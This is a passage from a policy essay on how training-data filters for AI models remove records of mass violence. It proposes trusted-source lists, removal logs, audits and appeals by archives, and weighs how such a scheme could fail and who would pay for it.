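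An archive should be able to submit its web address and learn whether a filter removed its pages and, if so, which filter. The European Commission already encourages developers to give copyright holders similar information by telling them, on request, whether a particular site was scraped for training. This disclosure is voluntary and concerns what a developer used, but a developer with a removal log could just as easily report what it removed.

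In the platform cases, an appeal often restored one video but left in place the rule that had removed it. If the archive's challenge to a training filter is right, the developer can correct the rule for every similar page. The correction would usually have to wait for the next model, so it does little for people who use the current one.

Common Crawl accepts suggestions for what to crawl, at an earlier stage. Its *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025) reports that 67 people had contributed more than 4,700 web addresses for content in languages other than English by September 2025. An archive could suggest its own site this way, but a developer's filters could still remove it.

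Most of these steps have some precedent in training data, but no developer appears to have combined them to protect records of violence.

| Step | Closest trial on training data | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose test | Mendu and colleagues' topical label | That a published rule would work across a whole corpus |
| Trusted sources | ROOTS, to improve language coverage | That such a list would protect violent history |
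| Classification by purpose | HarmFormer, in English, with many errors | That adding the source would reduce those errors |
| Choice of treatment | Llama 3's detection without removal; Maini and colleagues' small models | That labelled atrocity records improve a model's knowledge |
| Unfiltered copy with provenance | FineWeb2 and ROOTS | That commercial developers would keep one |
| Audit | Dodge and colleagues' study of C4's removed pages | The documentary share, which nobody has measured |
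| Published results | Dolma's developers tested their toxicity filter on English dialects | That publication would lead to better filters |
| Challenges by archives | None found | The whole step, based on platform appeals |

### How the exception could fail

Trusted lists tend to favour institutions with money. A national museum has a large, stable website in English, while a survivors' association may have a few pages maintained by a volunteer. ROOTS shows how hard this bias is to avoid, even for people trying to. Its developers worked with Masakhane, a network for research on African languages, but the corpus has only 0.4 gigabytes of text in the languages it classes as African, compared with 1,322 gigabytes in those it classes as Eurasian, which include Arabic.

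A minimum size made the problem worse. Laurençon and colleagues dropped any site with less than 2 megabytes of text after cleaning, and only 147 collections from the suggested websites remained. Two megabytes is roughly 330,000 English words, so an association with 300 testimonies of 1,000 words each would have fallen below the limit. A list meant to protect history should set no minimum size for sites and should reserve places for groups from the regions where the violence happened.

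Some of the best sources may not want to be on a list of trusted sources. Archives that have signed the University of Virginia Library's statement oppose broad commercial training on their collections by default. Developers should protect trusted sources from wrongful filtering, but they should still respect an archive's refusal to have its collections used for training.

Propagandists will also try to get on the list. Myanmar's army ran Facebook pages that looked like independent news, and a government could set up a "documentation centre" to deny a massacre. The EU faced this problem when it gave media organisations special treatment on platforms. Under the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026), an outlet can declare its own status. It must state that it is editorially independent of governments and parties, answers to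 a regulator or a recognised press code, and has people check any AI-generated content it publishes.

Platforms should make these declarations public so that fact-checkers and other groups can report false ones. When a group reports a problem, the platform should ask the regulator or press council to confirm it. The platform should give reasons for rejecting an outlet, and may not reject one because its content breaks the platform's rules. That last condition would suit atrocity archives, since much of their content looks like a violation.

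The scheme requires an outlet to have a regulator or a press code in an EU member state, which a group documenting killings in Darfur is unlikely to have. A developer could instead ask for evidence of how a group collects and checks its material, which is what persuaded the International Court of Justice to rely on UN investigators' reports about Myanmar. Two established archives could also vouch for a new one, though this would give established archives a lot of power.

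Lists also go out of date. When Common Crawl looked for the Arabic sites on a list that the researchers had donated earlier that year, it found 8,772 of them in its three latest crawls, and 801 of those (9 percent) no longer showed any Arabic. Some may have changed owners, and a propagandist could buy a defunct archive's address to exploit its reputation. Each entry should therefore include the dates it covers. If an archive closed in 2021, only pages captured before it closed would be protected. Crawls already record the capture time, so software could apply this automatically.

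### Who would pay

Developers can fairly reply that they have little reason to do any of this. Customers pay for models that write code and answer questions, and few will notice if a model has no information about one village. The main beneficiaries would be survivors, historians and investigators, who don't pay for the filters. Publishing the results could also be expensive, since copyright holders could use a detailed log to see which pages a company copied.

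Cost is a weak objection to the early steps. A log, an audit in ten languages and a review of 30,000 sites would take about four working years and very little storage, which is trivial compared with the cost of training a leading model. Heavy toxicity filtering made Longpre and colleagues' models worse at recognising abuse, so a company that sells moderation tools also has a commercial reason to keep more of this material.

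The objection is much stronger for publication and challenges, which mostly create work and legal risk. Open projects such as FineWeb2 have gone furthest, partly because they exist to share data. Commercial developers will probably need a legal requirement, though a modest one could be enough. The European Commission could add one figure to the summary it already requires. An independent auditor would sample the pages that harm filters removed and estimate what share of them were documentary. The figure would not identify any page and would reveal little about how the filters work.
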